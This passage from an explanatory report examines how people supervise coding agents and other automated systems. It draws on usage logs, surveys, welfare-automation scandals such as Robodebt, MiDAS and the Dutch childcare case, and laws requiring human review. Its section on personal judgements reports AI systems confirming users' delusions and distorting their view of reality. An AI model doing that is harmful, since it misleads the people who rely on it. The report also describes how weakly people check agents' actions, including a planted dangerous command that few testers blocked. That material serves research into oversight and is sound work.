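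Users also supervised the agent differently as they gained experience. By default, Claude Code asks for permission before each action, but users can switch to full automatic approval. People with fewer than 50 sessions used full automatic approval in about 20% of their sessions, compared with more than 40% for people with 750. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of runs, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions.

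The comparison between new and experienced users may overstate how much people change with experience. It covers accounts opened after 19 September 2025, so anyone who reached 750 sessions by mid-February had averaged about five a day. People who used the agent this often may have trusted it more from the start.

### Deployment overhang

The longest runs grew smoothly while Anthropic was releasing new models. If better models had been the only cause, run lengths should have jumped with each release. Anthropic suggests that heavy users came to trust the agent and gave it more ambitious tasks, and that the product around the model improved. A programmer who has watched an agent fix fifty bugs may let it fix the next one without watching, even if the model hasn't changed.

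The company concludes that its models could handle significantly more autonomy than users gave them. Because of this gap, called a deployment overhang, users could keep delegating more even if the models stopped improving.

The size of the overhang is hard to estimate. Anthropic points out that one of its models had a time horizon of nearly five hours, while the longest runs lasted about 42 minutes. But it warns that these figures aren't directly comparable, because time horizons are measured in human working time. In a 42-minute run, a model could already be doing a task that would take a person five hours.

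The smooth growth in run length is also imperfect evidence of trust, because the mix of users was changing. After mid-January, the longest runs became somewhat shorter, although the models had presumably not got worse. The number of users had doubled by mid-February, and Anthropic suggests that people may have returned from holiday hobby projects to more narrowly defined work. Similar changes in users or their work could have lengthened the runs earlier.

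Differences between people with access to the same models are better evidence that capability isn't the only limit. In *The Shift to Agentic AI*, Johnston, Holtz and colleagues (2026), all employed or paid by OpenAI, studied the use of Codex, the company's agent for coding and office work. Among people who had used either Codex or ChatGPT in the four weeks to 11 June 2026, fewer than 1% of those with individual accounts had used Codex, compared with 17.3% of those with organisational accounts and almost all OpenAI staff.

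Even within OpenAI, some departments switched to Codex much later than others. By January, engineers were doing more than half of their AI work through Codex, measured by the amount of text produced, while legal and recruiting staff barely used it. Those departments reached about 20% by early April and about 75% within another month. OpenAI was running training sessions and improving the product at the time, but much of the delay probably came from habit and unfamiliarity, which people could also overcome if AI stopped improving.

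People also gave Codex bigger tasks. The share of individual users who gave it at least one task that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose from 2.1% in December 2025 to 25.6% in May 2026. An AI classifier estimated these times from a small sample of users who had agreed to share their data. Johnston and colleagues attribute the growth to both better models and users' experience, but we can't tell from their figures how much each contributed.

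### Is oversight getting weaker?

Automatic approval may have risen because people have stopped checking every step and now intervene when something goes wrong. Anthropic favours this explanation over the possibility that people are paying less attention, because interruptions rose too.

Approving every step was already a weak check. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approved 97% of permission requests. In an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, the researchers replaced one request with a clearly dangerous command, and only 13.6% blocked it. The blocking rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more requests. Anthropic published these results to explain why it was replacing most permission requests with automated checks, so it had a reason to emphasise the weakness of human approval. The testers also weren't protecting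 their own files. Still, the results suggest that a user who stops approving each action may not give up much protection.

Users were far more critical of plans, rejecting 39% of those Claude Code presented for approval. This fits the idea that people concentrate on the larger decisions, although plans may also contain more to object to.

The rise in interruptions is harder to interpret. Someone who approves every action can refuse a bad one without interrupting, so some increase is almost inevitable once that person switches to automatic approval. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much. These users were clearly paying attention to their projects, but they might not have noticed a dangerous command.

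Independent logs also suggest that users stay involved. For *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions from programmers who chose to publish their logs. The share of sessions in which an agent wrote nearly all the final code rose from under 20% to over 50% between February and September 2026. Yet Claude Code users still interrupted about 4.5% of runs and corrected or rejected the agent's work after about 46% of their prompts.

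Users still let many faults through. An automated scanner found 0.47 new security weaknesses per 1,000 lines in sessions where the agent wrote nearly all the code, compared with 0.12 where people wrote all of it. The agent may not have caused the whole difference, because the two kinds of session may have involved different work. Baumann and colleagues also found that Claude Code asked for clarification in only about 3% of runs, less often than users interrupted it. Anthropic had found that it asked more often than users interrupted it, and had presented its questions as an important form of oversight.

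People may also check the code carefully but not what the agent does while writing it. An agent can delete data or read a secret file without leaving a trace in the code. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026) surveyed 203 developers for *From Delegation to Action Approval*. Of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the code, 61% still often approved some kind of action without a close look. Developers who knew of security incidents or worrying practices were more likely to approve actions this way, so awareness alone doesn't seem to make people careful.

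The evidence better fits a change in how people supervise agents than a general loss of attention. But none of these logs tracks whether users catch a larger or smaller share of serious errors as they gain experience.

Intervening later also works only if the user can still undo the damage. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the actions its models took through other companies' software were irreversible, as when a model emails a customer. The share could be much higher in a benefits office, where a claimant may lose her home before anyone corrects a wrongful refusal.

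### What experts delegate

In coding, experts seem to delegate more with each instruction than less expert users do, which is the opposite of what we would expect if delegation were mainly a sign of weak skills. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) covers about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026. An AI classifier rated each user's expertise in the task at hand, which could differ from their general ability. For example, an accountant who had never programmed could count as an expert if she knew exactly which rules a bookkeeping program had to follow.

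On average, people made about 70% of the decisions about what to do and 20% of those about how to do it. The agent typically took about 12 actions after an expert's instruction, compared with five after a novice's. Novices' sessions met the study's strictest test of success, which required evidence such as working code, 15% of the time, compared with 28% to 33% for people with at least intermediate expertise. When a session ran into trouble, novices gave up without producing any code 19% of the time, compared with 5% to 7% for everyone else.

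These results suggest that useful delegation depends on knowledge that people might lose by delegating. The loss could be hard to notice, because intermediate users did almost as well as experts. An office could lose its most experienced people and see little change in its success rate until it faced a problem that only they would have recognised.

AI classifiers rated both users' expertise and their success from the same transcripts, so users whose sessions went well may have looked more expert than they were. The study also compares different people, so it can't show whether anyone gained or lost expertise by using the agent.

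### When people hand over personal judgements

People also ask AI what to believe and how to live. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for harmful forms of this in 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that their beliefs are inaccurate, their value judgements aren't truly their own, or their actions don't fit their values. For example, someone who wants to protect a forest might ask AI to write a comment on a planning proposal and submit it although it doesn't express their view.

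A conversation rarely reveals a person's deeper values, so the researchers mainly measured the potential for disempowerment. The most common severe problem was the potential to distort someone's view of reality, often because the AI confirmed a delusion. This appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, 100 million conversations a day would include 76,000 such cases. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in about 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, but in under 1% of those about software.

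In a separate sample of user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe disempowerment potential received a higher share of positive ratings than average. Ratings were also above average when users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, but below average when users had acted on the AI's advice against their own values, often with signs of regret. User ratings are therefore a poor way to detect these problems, because people can't object to a distortion they haven't noticed.

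Sharma and colleagues, two of whom also co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people will probably have to compete with teams of humans and AI before they compete with AI alone. If people in those teams let AI replace their own values, and the teams still do better than unaided people, important economic and cultural work could gradually stop reflecting what people want. This could happen during a plateau, since the AI would not have to do a whole job alone. But the study measured private conversations, which don't show whether such teams are doing better than unaided people. A person who lets AI write a message to an ex-partner may also regret it without losing any influence over the economy or the state.

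The study's definition also leaves out much of what matters for institutional oversight. A prisoner could count as situationally empowered if she understood her circumstances and acted on her own values. Losing a skill counts as disempowerment only if the person needs it to see the world accurately, judge what matters or act on their values. Sharma and colleagues give the example of people losing the ability to navigate by the stars after GPS arrived, which they consider harmless.

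In the rated conversations, disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The rise was especially sharp around June 2025, soon after Anthropic released new models, but it continued over several months. The cause might be the new models, users' growing trust in AI, or a change in who left ratings, but the researchers couldn't tell which.

An AI system that doesn't change could also gain influence over its users. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) presents a theoretical model in which an advice system becomes more influential as its user stops second-guessing it, and its past answers affect how quickly that happens. In this model, the danger comes from continued use rather than the system's intelligence. A test before release might correctly find that no single answer could do much harm, but the same answer could do more harm a year later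 to a user who had stopped checking.

### Limits of the logs

Most usage logs belong to the companies that sell the AI systems. Anthropic acknowledges that AI labs often publish analyses of questions they chose themselves, and it has let three outside institutions design studies of its usage data. Public collections such as SWE-chat are easier to check, but their users tend to be unusual. For example, about 16% of SWE-chat's sessions come from the code project of the company that makes the logging tool.

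Much of the evidence also comes from software work, which accounts for nearly half of the actions in Anthropic's broader sample and most of the work in Claude Code. A programmer can run the code to see whether it works and can usually restore an earlier version. Anthropic notes that checking an agent's work in law, medicine or finance may take much more effort, which could make users slower to trust it. The added effort could also lead people who do trust the agent to miss more of its mistakes.

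The logs mostly cover individuals, who can easily take back the authority they give to AI. A programmer who regrets automatic approval can switch it off in seconds, but a benefits office that has dismissed half its caseworkers can't reverse that decision so quickly. Programmers, unlike benefits offices, also tend to suffer from the AI mistakes they miss.

### A test with an unchanged model

Models improved during every log study that tracked changes over time. To find out what would happen if they stopped improving, researchers would have to follow the same people while they used one unchanged model.

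A company could randomly assign several thousand new users to two groups. One would keep the same model, interface, default settings and prices for two years, while the other received every update. Researchers would follow everyone from their first session, count those who quit, and regularly give both groups tasks of similar difficulty. If the share of sessions using automatic approval rose from 20% to 35% in the first group and from 20% to 45% in the second, then 15 points of the second group's 25-point increase would have come without any improvement in AI.

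The researchers would also have to measure how well people supervised the agent. They could plant harmless errors at the same low rate throughout the study and record the share that users caught. If users caught 30% at the start and still caught 30% after two years, automatic approval would have increased without weakening this part of oversight. If they caught only 15% after two years, it would have weakened. The share might also rise as people learned the fixed model's weaknesses. The researchers could occasionally assign tasks without AI to test whether users could still do the work themselves.

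People in the first group would know that better models existed, so some would leave the study, and others might trust their old model less than if it were the best available. Fewer would leave if the study took place in a workplace where staff don't choose their own software. For example, a government could randomly assign dozens of benefits offices either to keep one approved version or to receive updates. Assigning whole offices would also account for caseworkers copying one another's habits. The researchers would need to record staffing and the time allowed for each review, since managers might cut both after a good first year.

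## Cases of automated decisions in government and business

Nobody has run a trial like that. But some governments have let simple software decide people's benefits for years, and courts, auditors and public inquiries have since worked out what happened. The software's basic methods hardly improved during those years, so these cases resemble a plateau in AI progress more closely than the usage logs do.

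### Robodebt

Many Australian benefits depend on what a person earns each fortnight. Between July 2015 and November 2019, the Department of Human Services ran a scheme, later known as Robodebt, to find people it had overpaid. Its software took the income employers had reported to the tax office, often for a whole year, and divided it evenly across fortnights. If the average was too high for the benefit a person had received in a fortnight, the software treated the benefit as overpaid.

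Suppose a woman is out of work for the first half of a year and correctly reports no income while on benefits. She finds a job and earns A$26,000 in the second half. The software would spread that evenly over the year's 26 fortnights, at A$1,000 each, and count A$13,000 as unreported income from the months when she was unemployed.

The Robodebt system needed only division and a few fixed rules. The royal commission that later investigated the scheme called the system "extremely rigid", according to iTnews' *Robodebt report calls for automated decision-making review body*.

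The department had compared its files with tax records for years, but only to decide which files to examine. Under that older process, described in the commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023), staff reviewed about 20,000 files a year. They contacted the person and, if that didn't explain why the records differed, asked the employer for details. Under Robodebt, the person had to go online and explain the difference, sometimes for work done five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep payslips for only six months. The department deliberately left the compliance team's phone number out of the letters. If someone didn't reply, the software used the average and raised a debt. In the trials, only about 40% of people had made contact.

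From September 2016 the department sent 20,000 notices a week, as many as the files its staff used to review in a year. AIhub's *The flawed algorithm at the heart of robodebt* (2023) quotes the commission's finding that there was "no meaningful human intervention" in calculating these debts or notifying people of them. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from 381,000 of them, according to the Federal Court of Australia's *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026). The judge also referred to many documented deaths connected to the debts.

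### Why Australia's checks failed

Australia had many formal checks, but they failed in practice. Government lawyers warned in 2014 that averaging might conflict with the law, but the proposal that went to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and stated that no new legislation was necessary. By January 2017 newspapers were running many stories about false debts. The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about government, examined the scheme that year. Officials gave him a new legal opinion that cited no statute or case in support of averaging, and he reported that the system raised accurate debts. Ministers then used his report to defend the scheme.

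People could also appeal to a tribunal, and several of its members cancelled debts because averaging couldn't prove them. The department corrected those cases but kept using averaging. It could do this quietly because the tribunal didn't publish its first-level decisions. In August 2018 outside solicitors sent the department responsible for welfare policy a draft opinion that averaging was not permissible, but nobody asked them to finish it.

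The officials in charge could have stopped the scheme, and some had good reason to think it was unlawful. Of the four conditions for effective oversight described earlier, they mainly lacked fitting intentions, since they were under pressure to produce the savings ministers wanted. This failure was different from the automation bias that researchers find in experiments.

Two benefit recipients went to the Federal Court in 2019 and forced the government to stop raising debts based only on averages. It stopped in November, almost three years after the problems had become public. In the first case, the department recalculated the woman's debt as zero, hoping to end the case before a judge could rule on averaging. But it also agreed to consult the Solicitor-General, who advised in September that averages alone could not establish a debt. The government settled the second case and accepted a court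 declaration to the same effect.

Compensation is taking much longer. In 2020 the government promised to refund or cancel the debts, and a 2021 settlement added A$112 million. The royal commission then uncovered documents the victims' lawyers had never seen, which led to a second settlement of up to A$548.5 million in June 2026, of which about 125,000 people will share A$475 million. Many can choose a fixed payment of A$1,000 or A$1,750, or apply for an individual assessment that can include up to A$50,000 for a psychiatric illness. Fixed payments are due between October 2026 and March 2027, according to Services Australia's *New robodebt class action settlement*, last updated in October 2026. Individual payments should start in mid-2028, nearly nine years after the scheme ended. A planned law would exempt the money from tax and benefit income tests, according to AAP News' *Compensation payouts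 to robodebt victims to be tax free*.

SBS News' *Robodebt victims share in millions as Australia's largest-ever class action settlement approved* (2026) puts the total cost to the government above A$2.4 billion. That total appears to include the A$1.76 billion of false debts, which the government was never owed. The two settlements come to about A$660 million. The government had expected the package of measures that included Robodebt to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

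### Michigan's MiDAS

Michigan had automated a similar process two years earlier. In October 2013 its Unemployment Insurance Agency began using the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System, or MiDAS, to decide who qualified for unemployment benefits and who had committed fraud. When records conflicted, the system could send the person a questionnaire and then find fraud without human involvement. Court records from *Cahoo v. SAS*, a lawsuit by people the state had accused, show that MiDAS used a rule much like Australia's and averaged a worker's earnings over a whole quarter.

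Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that MiDAS flagged 53,633 cases as fraud between October 2013 and August 2015. The state re-examined 22,427 and found no fraud in 20,965, or 93%. Later reviews found a lower error rate than this figure, which is sometimes given for the whole system. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) covers about 28,000 fraud cases from the same period. The agency had reversed 47.5% of those it had reviewed that year. The rate may have been higher in the first batch because it contained more cases that the computer had decided alone. If the 47.5% rate held for all 28,000 cases, the two reviews together would imply about 34,000 false accusations.

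The main formal check was the right to appeal, but people can appeal only if they learn of the accusation in time. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports that state auditors found the agency often failed to notify people properly in 2014, and they missed the deadline as a result. Those who did appeal faced a long wait. The backlog peaked at more than 26,000 cases in April 2015, according to FOX 17's *State audit shows unemployment agency's computer failed* (2016).

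In Michigan, 8% of appeals ended with the fraud finding upheld. Innocent people are presumably more likely to appeal, so this doesn't give the error rate for all fraud findings, but a rate this low is good reason for an agency to check its software. Appeals corrected individual mistakes in both Michigan and Australia, but for a long time neither agency used the results to correct the system.

In autumn 2015 the agency said that its employees would start double-checking MiDAS's findings, according to FOX 17's *New state audit highlights state unemployment agency's alleged shortcomings* (2016). Fully automatic accusations had lasted less than two years, but redress took much longer. A lawsuit was settled in 2017, and the legislature changed the law that year. In 2022 the state's Supreme Court ruled that victims could seek damages for violations of their constitutional rights. In 2024 a court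 approved a $20 million settlement, which would be $500 each if shared equally among the roughly 40,000 falsely accused people.

Michigan stopped the worst use of MiDAS but still depended on the software, which it couldn't get to work properly. A later state audit found that the agency relied on it extensively and planned to replace it the following year, Michigan Capitol Confidential reports. By then the agency was erring toward leniency and had set penalties too low in about half of fraud cases.

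### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

In the Netherlands, officials made the final decisions. The Dutch tax authority pays parents an allowance towards childcare, and from 2013 it used a risk model to choose which applications staff should examine. The model was trained on past cases and was more sophisticated than Robodebt, though far simpler than a modern language model. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), one of its risk factors was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials reviewed the applications with the highest scores, but the system didn't show them why a score was high, so they had little chance of noticing when a parent's nationality had raised her score.

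Much of the harm came from the repayment demands that followed. If parents had made a small mistake, such as failing to document part of their own contribution, the authority could demand the entire year's allowance back. For some families this meant tens of thousands of euros. Parents who appealed could still lose, because the country's highest administrative court accepted this all-or-nothing approach until October 2019.

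The national ombudsman criticised the authority in 2017 for stopping payments to several hundred families on the basis of a group investigation. Journalists at the newspaper *Trouw* and the broadcaster RTL Nieuws kept investigating, as did a few members of parliament. In December 2020 a parliamentary committee's report, *Unprecedented Injustice*, also blamed ministers, legislators and judges. The government resigned the following month. It had promised each victim at least €30,000, but by 2025 the authorities had recognised more than 40,000 parents as victims and were still processing claims.

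The Dutch case shows that having a human make the decision is not a sufficient safeguard. These officials had the authority to decide and presumably more than three minutes per file, but they lacked an explanation of the score, and the rules gave them little room to be lenient once they found a mistake.

### Six US welfare systems

The Australian, Michigan and Dutch systems all became scandals, so they may not be typical. *Hybrid Algorithmic Governance in U.S. Welfare Administration* (Dedyaev, 2026) compares MiDAS with five other systems, some of which caused no comparable scandal. Dedyaev scored each system at two or three points in time on six features: whether its actual purpose matched its stated one, how well appeals worked, how firmly the law required the system, at what point people took part in the decision, how the agency measured success, and who bore the burden of a false alarm.

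| System | Task | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Michigan, unemployment benefits | Finds suspected fraud | Accused people automatically, then faced legal limits |
| New York, unemployment benefits | Finds suspected fraud | Began in an emergency and became permanent |
| Illinois, Medicaid (public health insurance) | Assigns people to health plans | Spread across the state under a law that authorises it |
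| Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, child welfare | Estimates risks to children | Hardly changed in nine years |
| Washington State, foster care | Helps direct support to young people leaving care | The legislature strengthened its supportive purpose twice |
| Los Angeles County, homelessness | Identifies people who may need help | Remained supportive |

New York introduced its system in 2020 in response to the surge in unemployment claims during the pandemic. The state then made fraud detection part of a four-year modernisation plan and extended the system to a fund for workers who didn't qualify for ordinary benefits. An emergency measure could thus become lasting without any single decision to make it permanent. Meanwhile, appeals became harder. The agency could find fraud without proving intent, and claimants struggled to reach a person by phone.

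The agency publicly claimed it had prevented more than $36 billion of fraud. When the State Comptroller's auditors asked for evidence, the agency couldn't document the figure and refused to give them the data to check it. The auditors had no power to force a change, and a bill on the subject passed one house of the legislature but never got a vote in the other.

In Illinois, an algorithm assigns a health plan to people on Medicaid who don't choose one. Their silence legally counts as consent, and the plan becomes fixed after 90 days. The arrangement now covers about 80% of the state's Medicaid recipients. The law authorises tying people's entitlements to the algorithm's choice, so an administrator who came to distrust the algorithm might need new legislation to remove it entirely. This could plausibly lock the algorithm in, but Dedyaev describes no attempt to remove it, so nobody has tested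 how hard that would be. Assigning someone to a health plan is also much less harmful than accusing them of fraud.

Dedyaev explains the pattern as a "ratchet". An agency can count the money it saves and the fraud it detects, and politicians can boast about both. The evictions and family crises it prevents by helping people are harder to count. Routine budget politics therefore pushes systems towards control, and reversing that shift requires a court ruling, legislation or a scandal. Dedyaev found no case in which an ordinary management decision had reversed it.

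The Los Angeles system, like several of the others, predicts risk from the records of several agencies, but if it makes a mistake, the county may help someone who didn't need it. In Michigan, the people whom the state's system falsely accused had to pay. Dedyaev considers this choice of who bears the cost of errors the most important of the six features. In Los Angeles, people also exercise judgement before the algorithm's output becomes a decision, outside evaluation is continuing, and no law makes anyone's entitlement depend on the model.

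The theory fits these cases well, but partly because Dedyaev chose each one to illustrate a part of it. Only one person did the scoring. The claim that reversal is difficult rests mainly on MiDAS, and Dedyaev overstates how long that reversal took by writing that turning the system off took nine years, a period that runs to the 2024 compensation settlement. The paper also traces MiDAS to the pandemic, although the system started in 2013. Washington's legislature passed two supportive laws within four years without a scandal on the scale of Michigan's, but these laws strengthened a system that was already supportive, so they don't show that a harmful one is easy to fix.

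### An insurer that harmed patients, and two firms that reversed course

The US health insurer Cigna kept doctors in its process for refusing payment requests but gave them almost nothing to do. In 2023, the nonprofit news organisation ProPublica used internal documents to report on a Cigna system called PxDx. The system checked whether each test or treatment was on the company's list of those acceptable for the patient's diagnosis. If it wasn't, a company doctor signed the refusal, often in a batch with many others. Over two months in 2022, Cigna's doctors refused more than 300,000 requests this way and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each. That comes to about 100 hours, compared with 15,000 hours at the three minutes per file that the rushed caseworkers in the benefits office spent.

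Cigna disputed the report. It said the system sped up payment for common, low-cost procedures and that patients had already received the care, though many of them then got the bill. The number of wrongful refusals is unknown, because a mismatch with the list can be a valid reason not to pay. In one internal forecast, Cigna expected only about 5% of patients to appeal. In March 2025 a federal judge in California allowed part of a lawsuit over the system to proceed.

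A company can change course much faster when errors or poor service hurt the company itself. In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because an AI voice bot was handling calls. The staff's union objected that call volumes were rising and that the bank was offering overtime and asking team leaders to answer phones, and it took the dispute to Australia's workplace tribunal. In August, Bloomberg reported that the bank had apologised, admitted that it had been wrong to consider the jobs redundant, and let the staff keep them.

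Klarna, a Swedish payments company, announced in February 2024 that its AI assistant was doing the work of 700 full-time customer service agents. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that too much attention to cost had lowered the quality of service. The company started recruiting people again so that customers could always reach a human.

The bank kept the bot, and Klarna's assistant continued to handle most customer conversations. Both firms corrected how much work they delegated to AI, which was relatively easy because the bank still employed the people it needed and Klarna could train new customer service agents fairly quickly.

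The reversals also concerned service rather than oversight. A bank notices longer phone queues much sooner than it notices wrongly refused loans.

### How much did automation cause?

Institutions often introduce a new algorithm together with a new policy, which makes their effects hard to separate. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (Liu, Raji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of risk scores in US courts. Jail populations fell in some places that introduced the scores during wider reforms, but prosecutors had also changed their behaviour. The same problem arises when a government automates benefits while it cracks down on fraud.

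A human in the loop would not have been enough to fix Robodebt, although many people have concluded that it would. The lawyer Raymond Sun, in IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk*, sums up the royal commission's message as "There should have been a human in the loop". But in 2015 the department ran a manual version of the scheme, in which staff used the same employer data to raise debts against people who didn't respond. Human involvement didn't help, because the staff followed the same bad rule. The old system worked better because officials had to find evidence of a debt.

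Automation made the policy possible on this scale. The original plan covered 866,857 possible overpayments, which staff would have needed 43 years to review at 20,000 files a year. The government might have hired more people, but the promised savings depended on using very few, and software allowed it to assume that hundreds of thousands of investigations would cost almost nothing.

If the department had adopted the unlawful rule but kept its old pace, staff would have processed about 87,000 files over the scheme's four years and four months, so at most 87,000 people could have received false debts, instead of 433,000. By this rough estimate, automation was responsible for at least four fifths of the victims. Without the rule, though, none of them would have received an unlawful debt based on averaging. Both the rule and the software were necessary for harm on that scale, so it makes little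 sense to divide the blame into shares that add up to 100%.

The scheme lasted for political reasons. The commission found that there was very little welfare fraud, although politicians had long encouraged the public to think otherwise. In 2015 the responsible minister, Scott Morrison, promised to be a "strong welfare cop on the beat". A government that had promised this had little reason to welcome evidence that the debts it claimed were false. Officials received that evidence from tribunal members, journalists and their own lawyers, so more information alone would probably not have stopped them.

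Automation probably explains less of the harm in the Netherlands. The risk model affected which parents came under suspicion, and it appears to have made the process more discriminatory. But the all-or-nothing demands came from how people interpreted the law, and human investigators had also targeted whole groups of parents without using the model. Even with a perfectly accurate risk model, some parents would have faced financial ruin over trivial mistakes.

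### Who stopped these systems

Software from 2013 or 2015 was enough to disable oversight at these agencies, so the same thing could happen even if AI stops improving. The software didn't have to be more capable than its overseers, because it was cheap enough to process many cases and official enough that people had to prove it wrong.

Crude technology also made the systems easier to defeat. People could use a few payslips to show that Robodebt had counted income they never earned, and a judge could understand the error without an expert. A better AI system might weigh hundreds of details and be wrong much less often. But its remaining mistakes would be harder to prove, and an agency could more credibly dismiss them as isolated cases, so the people harmed could have less chance of winning.

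All three governments eventually stopped the worst practices, which counts against the idea that such failures become permanent. The Australian Government accepts that its institutional checks should have ended the scheme "long before" the Federal Court found it unlawful. Two determined people and their lawyers did more to end it than the Ombudsman. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) asked the government to consider the importance of such legal work when it funds legal aid and community legal centres. It also proposed publishing important tribunal decisions and creating or expanding a body to audit automated decisions. The government accepted all 56 recommendations, some only in principle.

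The people who corrected these systems relied on knowledge that the software hadn't replaced. The welfare policy department sought outside legal advice in 2018 partly because of an article by Terry Carney, a law professor and former tribunal member who understood how benefits worked. The human services department also had to bring in many temporary staff when its website failed and large numbers of people contacted the department with questions. If Australia had automated its benefits for thirty years, it might have had fewer people like Carney and nobody ready to answer the phones. The cases are therefore most informative about the early years of delegation, when a society still has the experts it had before automation.

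### The failures nobody has found

We know about these systems because somebody exposed them, so they may not be typical. Systems that work well rarely make the news, and a list of scandals therefore exaggerates how often automation goes wrong. It also exaggerates how often people correct failures, because the failures we hear about have had publicity, which helps to end them.

Suppose a country has 100 automated systems and ten of them do serious harm. Journalists expose four of those ten, and courts stop three of those four. Someone who reads the news will conclude that three out of four harmful systems get stopped, although the real figure is three out of ten. They will also hear little about the 90 systems that do no serious harm.

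Whether people complain also depends on the kind of error. Robodebt sent people a demand for money, often thousands of dollars, which they were bound to notice. A system that pays everyone 3% too little, or never tells eligible people about a benefit, gives them much less reason to complain. Dedyaev acknowledges a similar gap in the evidence, since more public documents are available where there has been a conflict.

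Public registers of algorithms could reveal some of the less visible systems, but an entry may not contain enough information to judge the risks. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines a Dutch city whose register lists 18 algorithms in use. One helps caseworkers decide who is eligible for welfare by applying coded versions of the legal rules. The researchers asked eight people from the city's staff, ombudsmen's offices and civil society groups to map how the system worked in practice. Together they identified possible failures that nobody could have seen from the register alone, including wrongful refusals that people couldn't contest. The study didn't establish that any of these failures had happened.

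A government could get a more representative picture of its automated decisions by choosing systems at random from its inventory, including those that nobody has complained about. Experienced staff could decide a few hundred past cases from each system again without seeing the software's decisions, then investigate every disagreement. The review should also include people who never applied or who gave up halfway, because a sample of completed decisions would miss them. It would also show whether the agency still had enough staff who could decide a case without the software.

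## Laws that require a human decision-maker

Many laws try to prevent harmful automated decisions by requiring a person to take part. The best-known European example is Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since 2018.

### Article 22 and the word "solely"

Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing someone housing support would count. An organisation can still automate such decisions if a contract with the person makes it necessary, if the person explicitly consents, or if a law with suitable safeguards authorises it. Under the contract and consent exceptions, people must at least be able to give their side, contest the decision and get a human to intervene. Under the third exception, a legislature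 could pass a law, with those suitable safeguards, that lets the benefits office send out refusals automatically.

Most disputes are about the word "solely", because an organisation could try to avoid Article 22 by having somebody sign each decision. To prevent this, European data protection regulators wrote in their 2018 guidelines that human involvement must be more than a token gesture and come from somebody with the authority and competence to change the decision.

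The leading court ruling concerns SCHUFA, a German credit agency. A bank refused an applicant a loan after SCHUFA gave them a poor credit score. SCHUFA argued that it had only supplied the score and that the bank had made the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. By the same reasoning, an AI recommendation that caseworkers nearly always follow might count as the decision, even if a caseworker signs the letter. This is less certain when the same office produces the recommendation and signs the letter, because the ruling involved two separate companies.

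Courts can also examine what a reviewer did. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered Uber's claim that staff had reviewed fraud accusations before the company deactivated several drivers' accounts. The court found that the staff's involvement was little more than symbolic. But the drivers had to sue to establish this, and few benefit claimants could do the same.

The United Kingdom kept a version of Article 22 when it left the EU, then loosened it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Organisations can now automate most significant decisions without relying on one of the three exceptions, but they have to inform people and let them respond, ask for human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. The new law defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement", which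 makes a token signature harder to defend. But for most decisions, people now have to invoke the safeguards themselves after the decision, and their protection depends on how well the appeal works.

### Article 14 and its postponement

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers to build "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. These include systems that public authorities use to decide who gets benefits and systems that banks use to score borrowers. An overseer should be able to understand the system's limits, notice when it malfunctions, stay aware of automation bias, override an output and stop the system. Article 26 requires the organisation using the system to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority, and to support them.

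These duties cover much of what the sign-off caseworker lacks. But neither article sets a minimum time for reviewing a file or a minimum share of errors that overseers must catch, so an office could train its caseworkers well and still give them three minutes per file.

Article 14 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. A month earlier, the EU adopted *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postponed it to 2 December 2027 for uses such as benefits and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The regulation attributes the delay to technical standards and national authorities that weren't ready. It also weakened a duty to train staff. Organisations must now take measures to support their staff's understanding of AI, but don't have to guarantee "any specific level" of it.

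Existing systems get a longer exemption, which a plateau could make permanent. If a system is on the market before the deadline, the high-risk rules apply to it only once its design changes significantly, and the developer can keep selling new copies of the same model. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless, but those for private companies have no end date. While AI is improving, companies replace their systems often, so the exemption should gradually disappear. If AI stopped improving, a bank might use a credit-scoring system from 2027 for decades without Article 14 ever applying to it. Routine updates might eventually add up to a significant change, but the exemption would give the bank a reason to avoid them. A fixed end date for private systems would prevent this.

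### Ben Green's case against human oversight policies

Ben Green, who studies government algorithms at the University of Michigan, argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021) that rules like these can do harm. Of the 41 policies Green reviewed, 20 restrict decisions made "solely" by automated means, 14 emphasise officials' discretion to depart from the algorithm, and seven require "meaningful" human input.

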